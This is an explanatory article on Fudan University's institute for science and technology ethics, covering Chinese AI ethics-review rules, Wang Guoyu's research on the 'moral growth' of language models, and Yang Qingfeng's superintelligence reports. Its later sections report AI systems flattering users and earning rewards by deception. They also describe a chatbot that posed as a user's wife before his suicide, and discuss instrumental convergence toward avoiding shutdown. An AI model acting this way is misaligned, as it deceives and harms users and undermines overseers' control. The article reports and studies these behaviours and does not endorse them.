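# The Fudan Institute of Science and Technology Ethics and Human Future

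## What is the institute, and why was it founded?

The Fudan Institute of Science and Technology Ethics and Human Future is a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. Its staff study the ethics of new technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence, medicine and neurotechnology (devices that read or alter the activity of the brain and nerves). The university founded it in November 2022 with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national body of Chinese scientific societies. The philosopher Wang Guoyu directs it. Its staff also teach, advise government and work on ethics review, the process of checking research and technology projects against ethical rules before they start and while they run.

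The institute's Chinese name is 中国科协-复旦大学科技伦理与人类未来研究院, literally the CAST–Fudan University Research Institute for Science and Technology Ethics and the Human Future. The phrase 科技伦理 (*keji lunli*), "science and technology ethics", is an established term in Chinese policy. It covers both the conduct of research and the effects of new technologies, so it applies to drug trials, gene-editing experiments and recommendation algorithms. The institute's English name varies. Its *Institute Overview* uses "CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future", while Fudan University's symposium report *Ethics in the AI Era* (2025) uses "CAST-Fudan Institute of Ethics and Human Futures". Other variants are also in use.

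### The founding

CAST and Fudan signed their agreement and unveiled the institute's nameplate on 13 November 2022. According to the university's newspaper (Fudan University, 2022), Wang Jinzhan of CAST's secretariat signed for the association and vice-president Chen Zhimin signed for the university.

Although CAST is not a ministry, it works close to the ministries and is named alongside them on both sets of ethics-review rules that China has issued since. It also connects the institute to the scientific societies, which the government expects to spread ethical rules among their members. Fudan supplies the scholars and the research. Fudan University's *Research Institutions* lists the institute among the School of Philosophy's centres, and the university also has schools of life sciences and computer science and seventeen affiliated hospitals. The 2022 plan was to draw teams from across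 these departments to work on two themes, global health ethics and the ethics of digital technology and AI.

At the ceremony, Wang Jinzhan said CAST should support the institute because Chinese science needed the work, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet) had made it a priority, and it fell within CAST's duties. Jiao Yang, Fudan's Party secretary, also spoke of serving national needs, and said the institute should help manage ethics better inside the university. Han Qide, CAST's honorary president, argued that ethics rests on philosophy, and philosophy on the question of what it means to be human, so the institute would have to let philosophy lead its work and make progress on theory before it could settle applied problems.

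### The policy behind it

The timing of the institute's founding supports the official reasons given in the opening speeches. Eight months earlier, in March 2022, the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council had issued their Opinions on strengthening the governance of science and technology ethics. China Justice Observer, a legal news site, describes the document as China's first national-level guidance on the subject. Opinions of this kind are policy instructions, not statutes, and ministries turn them into rules. The institute cites the Opinions as the background to its founding.

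The standard English text of *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* is the 2025 translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In it, the two offices concede that China's arrangements were incomplete and uneven between fields, and had difficulty keeping up with innovation. They set out five principles: human wellbeing, respect for life, fairness, risk control, and openness. They also want ethics considered at the start of a project, and rules that officials can adjust quickly as technology changes.

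Much of the institute's later programme seems to respond to this document. The two offices wanted institutes and think tanks to do theoretical and forward-looking research, Chinese scholars to join international discussions about rules, and universities to teach ethics courses. They also wanted a corps of professional ethics specialists and proposed a national China Society for Science and Technology Ethics. The society was still "preparatory" in November 2025, when the institute helped to organise its forum, according to *Ethics for an Intelligent Future* (CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future, 2025).

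### How ethics review works in China

Ethics committees for technology grew out of those in medicine. *The History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees* (Huang 2024), a paper from Fudan's School of Philosophy, traces their history from the Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up after the trial of Nazi doctors, to the 1975 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, which introduced review by an independent committee. In China, the Chinese Medical Association's ethics society proposed hospital ethics committees in 1994.

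Huang's case for extending these committees to AI rests on the Collingridge dilemma. Lawmakers who regulate a technology early know too little about it and may stifle it, but by the time they understand it, they can no longer steer it. A committee can act before the law does and revise its decisions more easily. Huang acknowledges that this work takes little philosophy. Members mostly apply principles that are already widely accepted and look for a judgement everyone can accept, a more modest aim than the one Han Qide had in mind.

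Ten bodies, including CAST, issued the trial Measures of 2023, which made ethics review a general duty from 1 December of that year. The text is available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Under the Measures, universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies are each responsible for reviewing their own work. An organisation must have a committee if it works in a field such as life science, medicine or AI and its research touches an ethically sensitive area. Others may set one up if they need it. The Measures define "ethical risk" and "minimal risk" but not "sensitive", so whether an organisation must have a committee depends largely on how it classifies its own projects.

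A committee needs at least seven members. They must include specialists in the relevant science and in ethics and law, people of different sexes, and someone from outside the organisation. An organisation that has no committee, or whose committee is not able to carry out a review, must commission another committee to do it.

On 20 March 2026, ten bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and again including CAST, issued trial Measures on ethics review and services for AI, which they made public in early April. The ministry's explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), treats the 2023 text as the general rule and the 2026 Measures as its adaptation to AI. The Measures cover research, development and other AI activities in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

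That scope is wide, but the duty to have a committee is narrower than some summaries suggest. In the translation included in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), Article 9 refers back to the 2023 rule and its two conditions, although the commentary on the same page applies the duty to every organisation engaged in AI development. A project may therefore need review even if its organisation does not need its own committee.

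Suppose a hospital team wants to train a model that reads chest scans. The team leader submits a plan with the algorithms, the source of the data, the test methods and the intended users, together with a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a written undertaking to follow the rules. The committee then examines six matters:

- whether the project has scientific and social value, and benefits that justify its risks;
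- whether the choice of training data and the design of the model are reasonable and guard against bias, discrimination and the exploitation of people by algorithm;
- whether the system holds up in unusual conditions, and whether users can control it and step in;
- whether the developers disclose its purpose, workings and risks, and can explain its results;
- whether logs allow someone to trace what happened at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified;
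- whether private data are safe.

At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and under the 2023 Measures a decision needs the agreement of two-thirds of those present. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. The official Chinese text, which the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprinted in its bulletin *清风物语* (2026), allows it to approve the project, send it back for revision and a second review, or reject it. The applicant has three working days to appeal. After approval, the committee checks on the project, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or stop it. Two reviewers can handle projects with everyday levels of risk under a simpler procedure, and an emergency review should take no more than 72 hours.

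Three kinds of AI development need a second review by outside experts: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake. A provincial authority or a ministry convenes a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the first committee. The authorities may waive this review if a system already goes through registration, filing or licensing that includes an ethics requirement, as can happen with recommendation algorithms and generative AI. The ministry presents the waiver as relief for companies, but it could also remove the second review for many of the systems most able to sway opinion.

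The AI Measures also set no penalties of their own. Penalties come from existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) by SESEC, a European standards project in China.

The mention of public opinion shows that ethics here includes political order. In its introduction to an earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, CSET describes committees as confirming that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the "Communist Party-led social order". This is an outside reading of a draft, but the final version does list public order among the things at risk, next to human dignity.

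Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the whole arrangement as having three tiers. At the national level, a science and technology ethics commission and its specialist subcommittees handle coordination. Regional and professional centres work across organisations. Committees inside universities, hospitals, institutes and companies carry the main responsibility and do most of the reviewing.

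The middle tier is the least developed. In 2022 and 2023 the authorities undertook only to "explore" service centres. The AI Measures let local governments and ministries set up these centres to review projects for others, train staff and give advice, but no centre may handle both the first and the second review of one project. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in selected provinces.

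### Aims, people and teaching

All these committees and centres need people who can do the work, and the institute's aims are largely meant to meet that need. The *Institute Overview* lists four priorities: to build a research platform, with a digital ethics laboratory and a journal; to train specialists at several levels under the label "Ethics+"; to create an international network that strengthens China's voice; and to advise on national strategy, including Shanghai's digital economy.

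By the time of that overview, the two founding themes had become four research areas: AI ethics, biomedical ethics, neurotechnology ethics and the "digitalisation of ethics". The first three are close to the fields on the state's list of risky research, which in 2023 already included implanted brain-computer interfaces and highly autonomous decision systems. Digitalisation of ethics probably means turning ethical rules and procedures into software, since the institute's best-known product is Mirror, an AI system for ethics review.

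The institute is small. In May 2026, its English page listed 8 full-time researchers, 5 postdoctoral fellows, 11 doctoral students and 2 master's students. One of the researchers, Yang Qingfeng, leads its reports on superintelligence. The CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future lists national and municipal agencies as funders, among them China's National Natural Science Foundation and the Ministry of Science and Technology, but doesn't give sums. The ministry also coordinates the supervision of science ethics nationwide, a system the institute studies. CAST, one of the institute's founders, helped write the rules for that system and co-signed them.

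The institute publishes the journal *Technoethics Inquiry* (《科技伦理研究》), but it contributes more to training by supporting Fudan's professional master's degree in applied ethics, which the School of Philosophy runs. The national authorities added the degree to the list of graduate subjects in 2022, the year of the Opinions. An article on Huanqiu, the *Global Times*'s Chinese site, argues that ethicists trained in one discipline cannot handle the problems that new technologies raise, and that graduates of the degree could take part in projects from start to finish. By the time of the overview, Fudan had admitted three cohorts, intended for jobs in government, research institutions and technology companies. Wang Guoyu chairs the degree's national steering committee, according to her profile on the *Dean* page of the CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future. The institute also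 leads the writing of national textbooks on medical ethics and applied ethics.

The institute aims to build an academic system and a "discourse system" (话语体系, *huayu tixi*) for science and technology ethics with Chinese characteristics, according to *科技伦理与人类未来研究院博士后工作站* (2026), Fudan University's page on the institute's postdoctoral programme. A discourse system is the set of concepts, terms and arguments people use to debate a subject. The aim of a Chinese one is for scholars to frame the problems in their own terms, and not only in terms taken from abroad. A related political term is 话语权 (*huayu quan*), "discourse power", which means having a say in how the rest of the world frames the issue. In 2022, Fudan University promised to help build an independent Chinese discourse system and to increase China's say in the global governance of science ethics.

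The institute's research is therefore hard to separate from its service to the country. A Chinese account of consent or human dignity, for example, might be good philosophy and might persuade people elsewhere, but its sponsors also want it to strengthen China's position when states negotiate rules. The institute has pursued this work with foreign partners, and those it names are all European universities, in Darmstadt, Munich, Amsterdam, Delft and Zurich.

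## How does its director, Wang Guoyu, think about the ethics of technology and AI?

Wang Guoyu came to AI through the German philosophy of technology. According to Fudan University's *Guoyu Wang* (2026), she earned her first degree in philosophy at Fudan in 1984, taught there for five years, and later earned a master's degree in philosophy and German literature at the Free University of Berlin. From 1996 she worked in Dalian, in north-east China. Dalian University of Technology awarded her doctorate in 2007 after joint training with the University of Stuttgart. She returned to Fudan in 2016 as a professor of philosophy, and in 2018 she published a book on the theory and mechanisms of German technology ethics. Much of her later work also combines theory and mechanisms, giving a philosophical account of what a technology does to people and then a recommendation about committees, education or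 design.

She also advises the bodies that make and apply the rules. She sits on the medical ethics subcommittee of the national ethics committee, on Shanghai's expert committee on AI ethics and governance, and on the supervisory committee of the National Natural Science Foundation, which helps fund the institute. AI-HSS (2025), a humanities institute at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, also lists her as co-chair of the China Computer Federation's committee on professional ethics.

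### From a digital world to models in the middle

In 2021 Wang and the computer scientist Mei Hong described a digital world developing in parallel with the real one. They traced its ethical problems to the fact that people and things in it are virtual and detached from their local settings. An anonymous online seller, for example, can cheat a customer without having to face them the next day, as a shopkeeper who cheats a neighbour would.

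Wang and Mei found three existing responses. Critics attack "dataism", the belief that the flow of data is the measure of all value. Designers build ethics into algorithms and objects, as a speed bump builds a traffic rule into the road. Governments use law and policy to steer innovation. Wang and Mei themselves proposed raising the public's ability to take part in digital change and its governance, with the kind of effort China puts into digital infrastructure. But skill alone doesn't give users a say in how a platform's algorithm works.

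A year later, Wang placed the digital between people and the real world rather than beside that world. *Ethics and governance of general models* (Teng, Wang and Wang, 2022) examines large AI models that developers train once on huge amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Her co-authors, Teng Yan and Wang Yingchun, worked at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which builds such models and helped fund the study. The three finished the paper a few months before ChatGPT appeared, when GPT-3 was the best-known example of these models.

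The argument depends mainly on two properties of these models. First, they develop abilities during training that no one designed, so developers cannot fully predict what a model will do. Second, many products are built on the same few models and designs, so a flaw in a shared model passes to everything built on it. Teng and colleagues examine the consequences in terms of algorithms, data and computing power.

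Their concern about algorithms is reliability. Google researchers altered a picture of a panda so slightly that no person would notice, and an image model confidently labelled it a gibbon. OpenAI's researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on a green apple, and their model classified it as an iPod with 99.7% probability. A person recognises a panda by its black ears and eye patches, but the model has only fitted statistical associations between images and labels. Such a mistake is harmless in a board game but could do great damage in a diagnosis or a criminal case.

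The paper raises concerns about prejudice and privacy in data. An image model that OpenAI tested on 10,000 photographs of faces was more likely to label men and people under 20 as criminals, and women as nannies. Text from the open web contains names, addresses and medical details, which a model may leak and a fraudster may use.

Computing power raises a question of justice because people in rich countries get most of the benefit, while poorer countries and later generations bear more of the warming. Training the language models in one 2019 study produced between 0.012 and 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Those models were small by later standards, so the figures are no guide to present systems, but the argument about justice doesn't depend on them.

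The paper's central philosophical idea is the "mirror" effect. A language model learns which words tend to occur together. If "bread and jam" is common in the training text, the model will suggest "jam" to a user who types "bread and". The model mirrors its training data, which cover only part of the world.

To explain what such a mirror does to its users, the authors turn to the American philosopher Don Ihde, who described four relations between people, technology and the world. Their breakfast example can illustrate all of them. Suppose a student in Shanghai is writing about what families eat in the morning, with a model whose training text is mostly British:

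- She accepts the suggested words as she types and writes through the model, as a short-sighted person sees through glasses (embodiment).
- She asks what families usually eat and reads the answer as a driver reads a dashboard (interpretation).
- She argues with the chatbot as if it were another person (otherness).
- She forgets that her keyboard is predicting words at all, as people forget the heating until it fails.

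In every case, jam comes to look normal and rice porridge does not. If the training text pairs a group of people with crime, the way it pairs bread with jam, the same mechanism spreads a stereotype. The paper therefore changes Ihde's "human–technology–world" to "human–model (data)–world".

They also conclude that people need to stay more closely involved when a model teaches children or assists a judge. We normally trust speakers only if they know what they are talking about, including the values behind their words and the consequences of them. A model largely substitutes correlation for causal understanding, and its workings are hard to interpret.

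The paper describes the remedies of the time as piecemeal. Perspective API, a widely used tool for filtering toxic text, gives a comment a score of 0.6 if six out of ten raters call it toxic. That score measures how many people object, not how bad the comment is, and raters from one culture may miss what offends people in another. OpenAI reviewed each proposed use of GPT-3, which the paper argues could leave too much ethical power with the supplier. It recommends interdisciplinary ethics committees with transparent rules and outside checks, training for developers and users, and "value-sensitive design", in which engineers consider the values at stake from the start. The paper criticizes Perspective for lacking a normative theory but does not choose one itself.

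### What counts as ethical governance

Committees and checks can also be unfair or badly run. Wang took up that problem in *Three Levels of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology* (2023), which she submitted three weeks after the institute opened. She distinguishes three senses in which people use the phrase "ethical governance of science and technology" (科技伦理治理). The first is dealing with ethical violations at the frontier of research. The second is using ethics as a tool of governance, a set of norms that bind researchers. The third is governance that is itself ethical, with a responsible process and a purpose that serves human wellbeing and that its practitioners can defend on moral grounds.

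For example, doctors might discover that a hospital's AI system for reading chest scans misses disease more often in women because most of the training scans came from men. At Wang's first level, the hospital investigates the failure and corrects it. At the second, the hospital's ethics committee applies norms before any failure occurs, requiring representative data, patients' consent and a doctor's check on each result. At the third, someone examines the committee itself. Its chair may hold shares in the supplier, or the committee may never have heard from a patient. In either case, the hospital could follow every norm and still govern the system badly.

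The third level is the most useful because it gives critics grounds to question the authorities as well as the researchers. A critic could ask, for example, whether the state can justify letting some opinion-shaping algorithms skip a second ethics review. Wang's definition provides a standard for answering that question but doesn't specify who has the power to enforce it.

In *Ethics committees promote responsible research in China*, a short article for international readers, Wang (2024) describes how research ethics developed in the country and argues that ethics review encourages responsible innovation. She leads and serves on such committees, so she is defending work she takes part in. To show that the committees change what researchers do, one would need to compare projects before and after review.

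### Can a language model grow morally?

Wang's most distinctive work on AI examines how far a model can be governed from within, through training, rather than from outside by committees. *Possibilities and challenges in the moral growth of large language models* (Wang, Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that the models' moral competence rose as developers enlarged them and trained them on human feedback. The paper calls this rise "moral growth".

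Moral growth describes what an existing training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has done to language models, and Wang's group uses the term to ask how far that training can go. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and they then adjust the first model to produce answers that score well. RLHF is one way to pursue value alignment, meaning AI behaviour that fits human values. Developers can also write fixed rules, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with an assault. Rules are predictable but cover only the cases that their writers foresaw.

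They take their stages of impulse, habit and character from the American philosopher John Dewey. *From “Customary Morality” to “Reflective Morality”*, a study of a physician's development, interprets Dewey as holding that people grow morally as they rely less on impulse and unexamined custom and more on reflection about consequences and values. He did not think of morality as a finished system of rules. He saw habit as more than repetition. *Engaging in moral learning*, a study of Dutch veterans and military chaplains, draws on his view that habits filter all experience and make up the self, so people change themselves by changing their habits. *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* describes Dewey's idea of character as the relations of habits to attitudes and to other habits, which together influence a person's final judgement.

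In a language model, impulse would be the raw tendency to continue a text in the most likely way, even if that produces insults. Feedback would turn some tendencies into steady habits, such as refusing to help with violence. To have character, the model would also have to connect those habits and examine them when they conflict.

The researchers tested the comparison on OpenAI's GPT series, using a beating as the basic case. They looked at basic moral cognition, judgement in dilemmas, and moral behaviour. Competence improved significantly across the series, which Wang and colleagues attribute to learning from experience, supported by human feedback. But the models did not reach the stage of character, and the researchers suggest this may be because the models lack self-consciousness. Wang and colleagues doubt that RLHF can fully align a model with human values, and also call for outside governance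 and law.

The suggestion about self-consciousness is the weakest part of this argument. If habits make up the self and character is how they fit together, a system with well-coordinated habits might have character without being aware of anything. Wang's group would need to show that moral reflection requires self-awareness. Dewey's theory also offers a simpler explanation, which is that RLHF provides a thin kind of experience. A model in training receives a score, while a child who hits a friend sees the friend cry and may lose the friendship.

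The score also reflects what particular raters like. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose 2020 article Wang's group cites, distinguishes AI that follows people's revealed preferences from AI that follows their values. Raters may prefer flattery, and *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how training that rewards agreement with users has made models favour pleasing answers over true ones. Such a model can appear moral until someone asks it to approve of something wrong.

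### Moral language and moral understanding

The models may only have learned to talk better, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) explains how this could happen. Human raters, or AI systems standing in for them, reward answers that invoke human rights, universal principles and the reduction of harm. Training therefore links moral dilemmas to that vocabulary, whether or not the model has internalised the principles. The study calls the result ventriloquism. If it is right, we should expect RLHF to produce better answers about a beating with or without understanding, and the parts of Wang's experiment on cognition and dilemmas cannot show which is the case.

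Wang had come close to this objection herself in 2022, when she and her co-authors argued that trust depends on a speaker understanding the words. Wang Wei, a colleague in Fudan's School of Philosophy, goes further in *Knowledgeable Ignorance*. He argues that large models produce fluent text on almost anything but know nothing, because they have no beliefs and cannot justify them.

How a model behaves is a better test than the words it uses, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-5 with requests for help with morally questionable acts. The model consistently condemned the acts and then frequently helped with them, although it always refused in a comparison case where the user stated a malicious purpose. The mismatch between what it said and what it did was greatest for acts that offend people without harming anyone. This weakens the result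 somewhat, since a tolerant person may also disapprove of a neighbour's choice and still help. Still, the finding shows that a model's stated judgement is a poor guide to what it will do.

Language models show another weakness in unfamiliar situations. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by a research group on AI and philosophy, gives most weight to two experiments that Kilov and colleagues ran in 2025. On standard ethical stories from published collections, GPT-4o scored significantly higher than non-expert humans on four of five measures of moral competence. The researchers then wrote new stories in which they hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones and removed loaded words that might alert a model to them. On these stories, the models lost their advantage. A model that does well only when the moral problem is obvious has some moral competence, but less than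 its first scores suggest.

Others think understanding matters less. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that language models reason about morality far better than the average person. The magazine also reports two studies in which leading models gave ethical advice at least as good as the advice in philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. People can judge advice on its merits, whatever produced it.

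Wang's claim therefore holds up best in a modest form. RLHF has made models better at recognising and discussing moral problems, and sometimes at refusing to take part in wrongdoing. But "growth" implies a disposition that carries over to new cases and governs action, and the later experiments count against that for the models they tested. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are no longer the newest models, and their successors may do better. Wang's group had already denied that the GPT models had character, so the objection weakens their use of the word "growth" more than it weakens their conclusion.

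Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese researchers writing in a psychology journal, reached a similar diagnosis in *Moral Endogeneity in Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Moral Development*. They conclude from existing research, without a new experiment, that AI combines a high level of moral cognition with weak and unstable moral judgement, marked bias and no moral mechanism of its own. One study they cite, from 2024, supports the claim of high moral cognition. In it, 299 US adults who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of humans on almost every dimension.

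Their remedy is "endogenous morality", which means training a model until it applies moral principles without outside prompting. They replace Dewey with the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that people progress from avoiding punishment to conforming to social rules to reasoning from general principles. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar progression for AI in six tiers. The first sets hard limits and penalties, and the second trains the model to balance several objectives. The model then learns to recognise social and emotional situations, and acquires altruistic principles by playing games with other AI agents. In the last two tiers, it applies its morality to new situations and derives universal principles.

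Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built this design or tested it in full. Kohlberg's scale also creates a difficulty for them. Its top stages use the language of universal principles, which, according to *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, ordinary training already produces without the substance. A test that grades a model's explanations could therefore place it at the top from the start, so Zhang and colleagues would have to grade what the model does in unfamiliar cases. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* also offers some support for their optimism. It cites a 2025 finding by An and Du that reinforcement learning on structured examples of moral reasoning can improve performance beyond the training examples. A different kind of training might therefore achieve what Wang's group doubts that RLHF can.

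### AI as a moral adviser

Wang has also considered the opposite relation, in which AI improves people. Her lecture of 19 December 2025, "Feasible Pathways for Moral Enhancement in AI", was about using technology to make humans, not AI, more moral, according to the AI-HSS review of the event.

She compared three routes. Biotechnology, such as gene editing, might alter a person's moral dispositions, but critics object that it would infringe free will. Virtual reality can let people experience a moral situation from the inside. However, it carries a risk of mind control, and what people learn in it may not change how they act outside it. Fudan University lists two 2026 articles on virtual reality that Wang co-wrote, one about moral enhancement and the other about teaching ethics through thought experiments.

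AI, the remaining route, could make a moral decision for a person, offer advice, or ask Socratic questions to help the person think it through. If a daughter were deciding whether to move her father into a care home, the first kind of system would choose for her. The second would recommend a choice and give reasons, and the third might ask what her father has said he wants and whether she would choose differently if money were no concern. Wang thought that AI should help people decide better without replacing or controlling them, and that the final decision must stay with humans. She added that the authorities should regulate algorithms and that companies also have ethical duties.

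Her position fits the 2025 paper, since a system without character is poorly suited to make the final decision. But the human decision may become a formality. If people rate a model's moral reasoning above that of other humans, as the adults in the 2024 study did, many may come to approve whatever it recommends. Socratic questioning carries the least risk of this because it gives the user no verdict to copy. Wang's rule is also stricter than some later thinking at her institute, in which an "Ethicist AI" would arbitrate between humans and advanced machines.

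## What does the institute say about superintelligence and long-term risk?

The idea of an AI that arbitrates between humans and machines comes from Yang Qingfeng. Yang leads the institute's work on superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly surpasses humans in the most important abilities. According to *Prof. YANG Qingfeng on Bridging Minds and Machines* (Zhou, 2025), Yang worked on the philosophy of memory before moving into the philosophy of AI in 2017.

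### The minority report

On 26 April 2025, Yang presented *ASI: Minority Report*, a report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), at the Shanghai Forum, an annual international conference. The "minority" in the title are the people who think superintelligence is feasible. In the report's summary, Yang (2025) argues that superintelligence is becoming a pressing practical problem while most people still treat it as science fiction.

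Yang's evidence is largely a change of opinion among scientists and executives. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1964 to little effect, but by 2025 Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were all discussing superintelligence as a real prospect. This shows that well-placed people take the idea seriously, though Altman, who runs OpenAI, also has a company to promote. Yang also lists three technical routes to superintelligence: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most tasks; embodied AI, which learns through a physical body; and interactive intelligence.

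The report's responses are technical, philosophical and ethical. On the technical side, Yang discusses aligning a superintelligence with human values. He also discusses model collapse, in which a model degrades after training on AI-generated data, and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs and the new model may lack some of the original's abilities. The summary treats both as problems to fix. Five months later, in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) considered using them to slow or weaken a superintelligence on purpose. He found using model collapse this way controversial, and thought that aligning a superintelligence involves a paradox because the weaker party has to prevail over the stronger.

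The philosophical response was at first the "Gödel bomb", a thought experiment about halting a superintelligence with a logical paradox, but its proposer has since abandoned it. Yang would replace it with a "human-as-ends" principle, under which a superintelligence should treat humans as its highest end and therefore shut itself down when ordered to, without arguing or copying itself elsewhere. A machine that reliably did this would already be safe, but developers would still need a way to instill the principle and check that the machine had adopted it.

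Yang recommended a virtue ethics of dedication and a "contractual ethics" between humans and machines as the ethical response, but he only outlined them. His later work is mainly about the contract.

### Disagreement at the forum

Liu Yongmou, a philosopher at Renmin University of China, is listed as a co-publisher of the report, but at its launch he called research on superintelligence a "dangerous fantasy". Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity’s Future* (2025) records two of his arguments. He said that relying on AGI to solve existing problems would be like putting out a fire with gunpowder, since AGI is itself an unknown. He also dismissed AGI as a marketing ploy by technology firms. These arguments fit together poorly, because a mere marketing ploy would not pose the danger he described. But his recommendation to limit AI to controllable, people-centred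 applications makes sense on either view.

In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas*, Yang (2026) later answered scholars who regard superintelligence as a new form of rhetoric. He grants that media stories about it can do harm, but thinks that dwelling on them distracts from what superintelligence would mean for human existence. This reply defends the importance of the subject but does not address how likely superintelligence is. In his 2025 paper on the continuity of AI, Yang describes his method as philosophical speculation about a possible future.

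Young E. Rhee of Dongguk University in South Korea challenged the usual fear that a superintelligence would eliminate humans for efficiency, even without ill will. This fear depends on the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Rhee argued that goals grow out of a being's lived experience in a body and an environment, so a superintelligence would be subject to its material conditions. This may explain where its goals would come from, but it doesn't explain why a superintelligence would be kind, since humans also have bodies and lived experience and have still driven other species to extinction.

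Yan Hongxiu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the report's other co-publisher, listed four ways in which alignment fails:

- the trained model has defects;
- the system earns its reward by deception, without doing what its designers wanted;
- it learns a goal that fits its training but generalises wrongly to new situations;
- it pursues means that are useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources or staying switched on (instrumental convergence).

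The last of these also counts against Rhee, because a robot that got its goals from experience would still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

### The two releases of 2026

Yang's team released its ethical response twice in 2026, both times with Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG). The team first presented it at the Shanghai Forum in April, according to CGAIG's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026). It released the response again under a new title on 17 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026).

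The July report is probably a reworked or expanded version of the April one, although neither announcement mentions the other report. Both announcements present their report as the sequel to the one from 2025, and the two reports have the same lead author, publishers and central ideas. The July report's technical appendix also cites web pages that its writers consulted in March, before the April launch. Twelve people wrote the July report, and Liu and Yan were among the advisers. It came with a companion volume on a slogan from the research institute of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies.

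In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite the government's new AI ethics-review Measures as one reason for writing. However, they start from the philosophical claim that most work on AI risk depends on three mistaken assumptions.

The first is that AI develops continuously from narrow systems through AGI to superintelligence. Yang had argued against this in *Reflection on AI Continuism and Ontological Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which identifies three breaks: AI turns from a tool into an agent, then becomes a knower in its own right, and finally changes what it is to exist as a human. He calls the last a "leap of existence", after Kierkegaard's leap of faith.

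Another assumption is that AI comes in levels, as in Google DeepMind's scale from "no AI" to "superhuman" or the risk classes of the EU's AI Act. Yang and colleagues point out that the technical standards for the EU's high-risk class are late, though this may only mean that standards take a long time to write. The remaining assumption is that AI is a tool, so its dangers are limited to misuse and malfunction.

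Their argument against continuity is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. To explain how governments should respond, they retell an ancient Chinese story in which the physician Bian Que watches a duke's illness move from the skin to the muscles, the gut and finally the marrow, where it can't be treated. They match each stage with a stronger response, from ethical guidelines up to the law, because risk "does not simply jump from absence to high intensity". Early treatment is good advice if danger grows gradually, but there may be no early stage to treat if superintelligence arrives as a leap.

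### Spherical risk

The Chinese edition of the report divides risks into two kinds. It associates narrow AI and AGI with empirical risks (经验性风险), which include misinformation, misuse, deception and hallucinations (false statements). It associates superintelligence with existential-ontological risks (存在论风险), which are changes in how people live and exist. English-speaking researchers generally use "existential risk" for human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Yang's term is broader and would cover a future in which everyone survives but people have become something else.

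The team bases its description of this second kind on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who holds that people always live inside shared spaces that shape them. "Bubbles" are intimate pairs, such as a mother and child. "Globes" are large communities, such as nations and religions. "Foam" is modern society, in which people live close together but apart. Conversation with an AI can create another such space, and "spherical risk" (球状风险) is the danger that arises inside it as the AI gradually changes how a person thinks and feels.

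The report's main case is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and took his own life two months later. His father sued Google. According to the report, the chatbot presented itself as his wife in a digital world and cut him off from the real world. Yang and colleagues see the relationship as a distorted bubble, in which one side had emotional needs and the other was not conscious and could not fulfill a partner's duties.

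The case makes spherical risk easier to take seriously, but it also weakens the link to superintelligence, because Gemini was an ordinary commercial product. If a 2025 chatbot could reshape a user's emotional life, this kind of risk already exists, and risks can't be neatly divided into present empirical ones and future ontological ones.

Yang and colleagues also claim that such risks cannot be calculated, because nobody has a stable basis for predicting how a model will behave or how its users will come to depend on it. This makes it hard to forecast a single case, but researchers can still compare groups of users over time. The report's bibliography includes a 2026 article in *Science* on how flattering AI makes people more dependent and less inclined to help others. The team's own proposal also depends on quantifying moral problems.

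### From social contract to intelligent contract

Yang and colleagues reason that if humans and AI shape each other in a shared space, rules imposed from outside will not be enough. They propose "intelligent-contract ethics" (智能契约伦理), under which humans and advanced AI would live by an ethical agreement that either side can ask to renegotiate.

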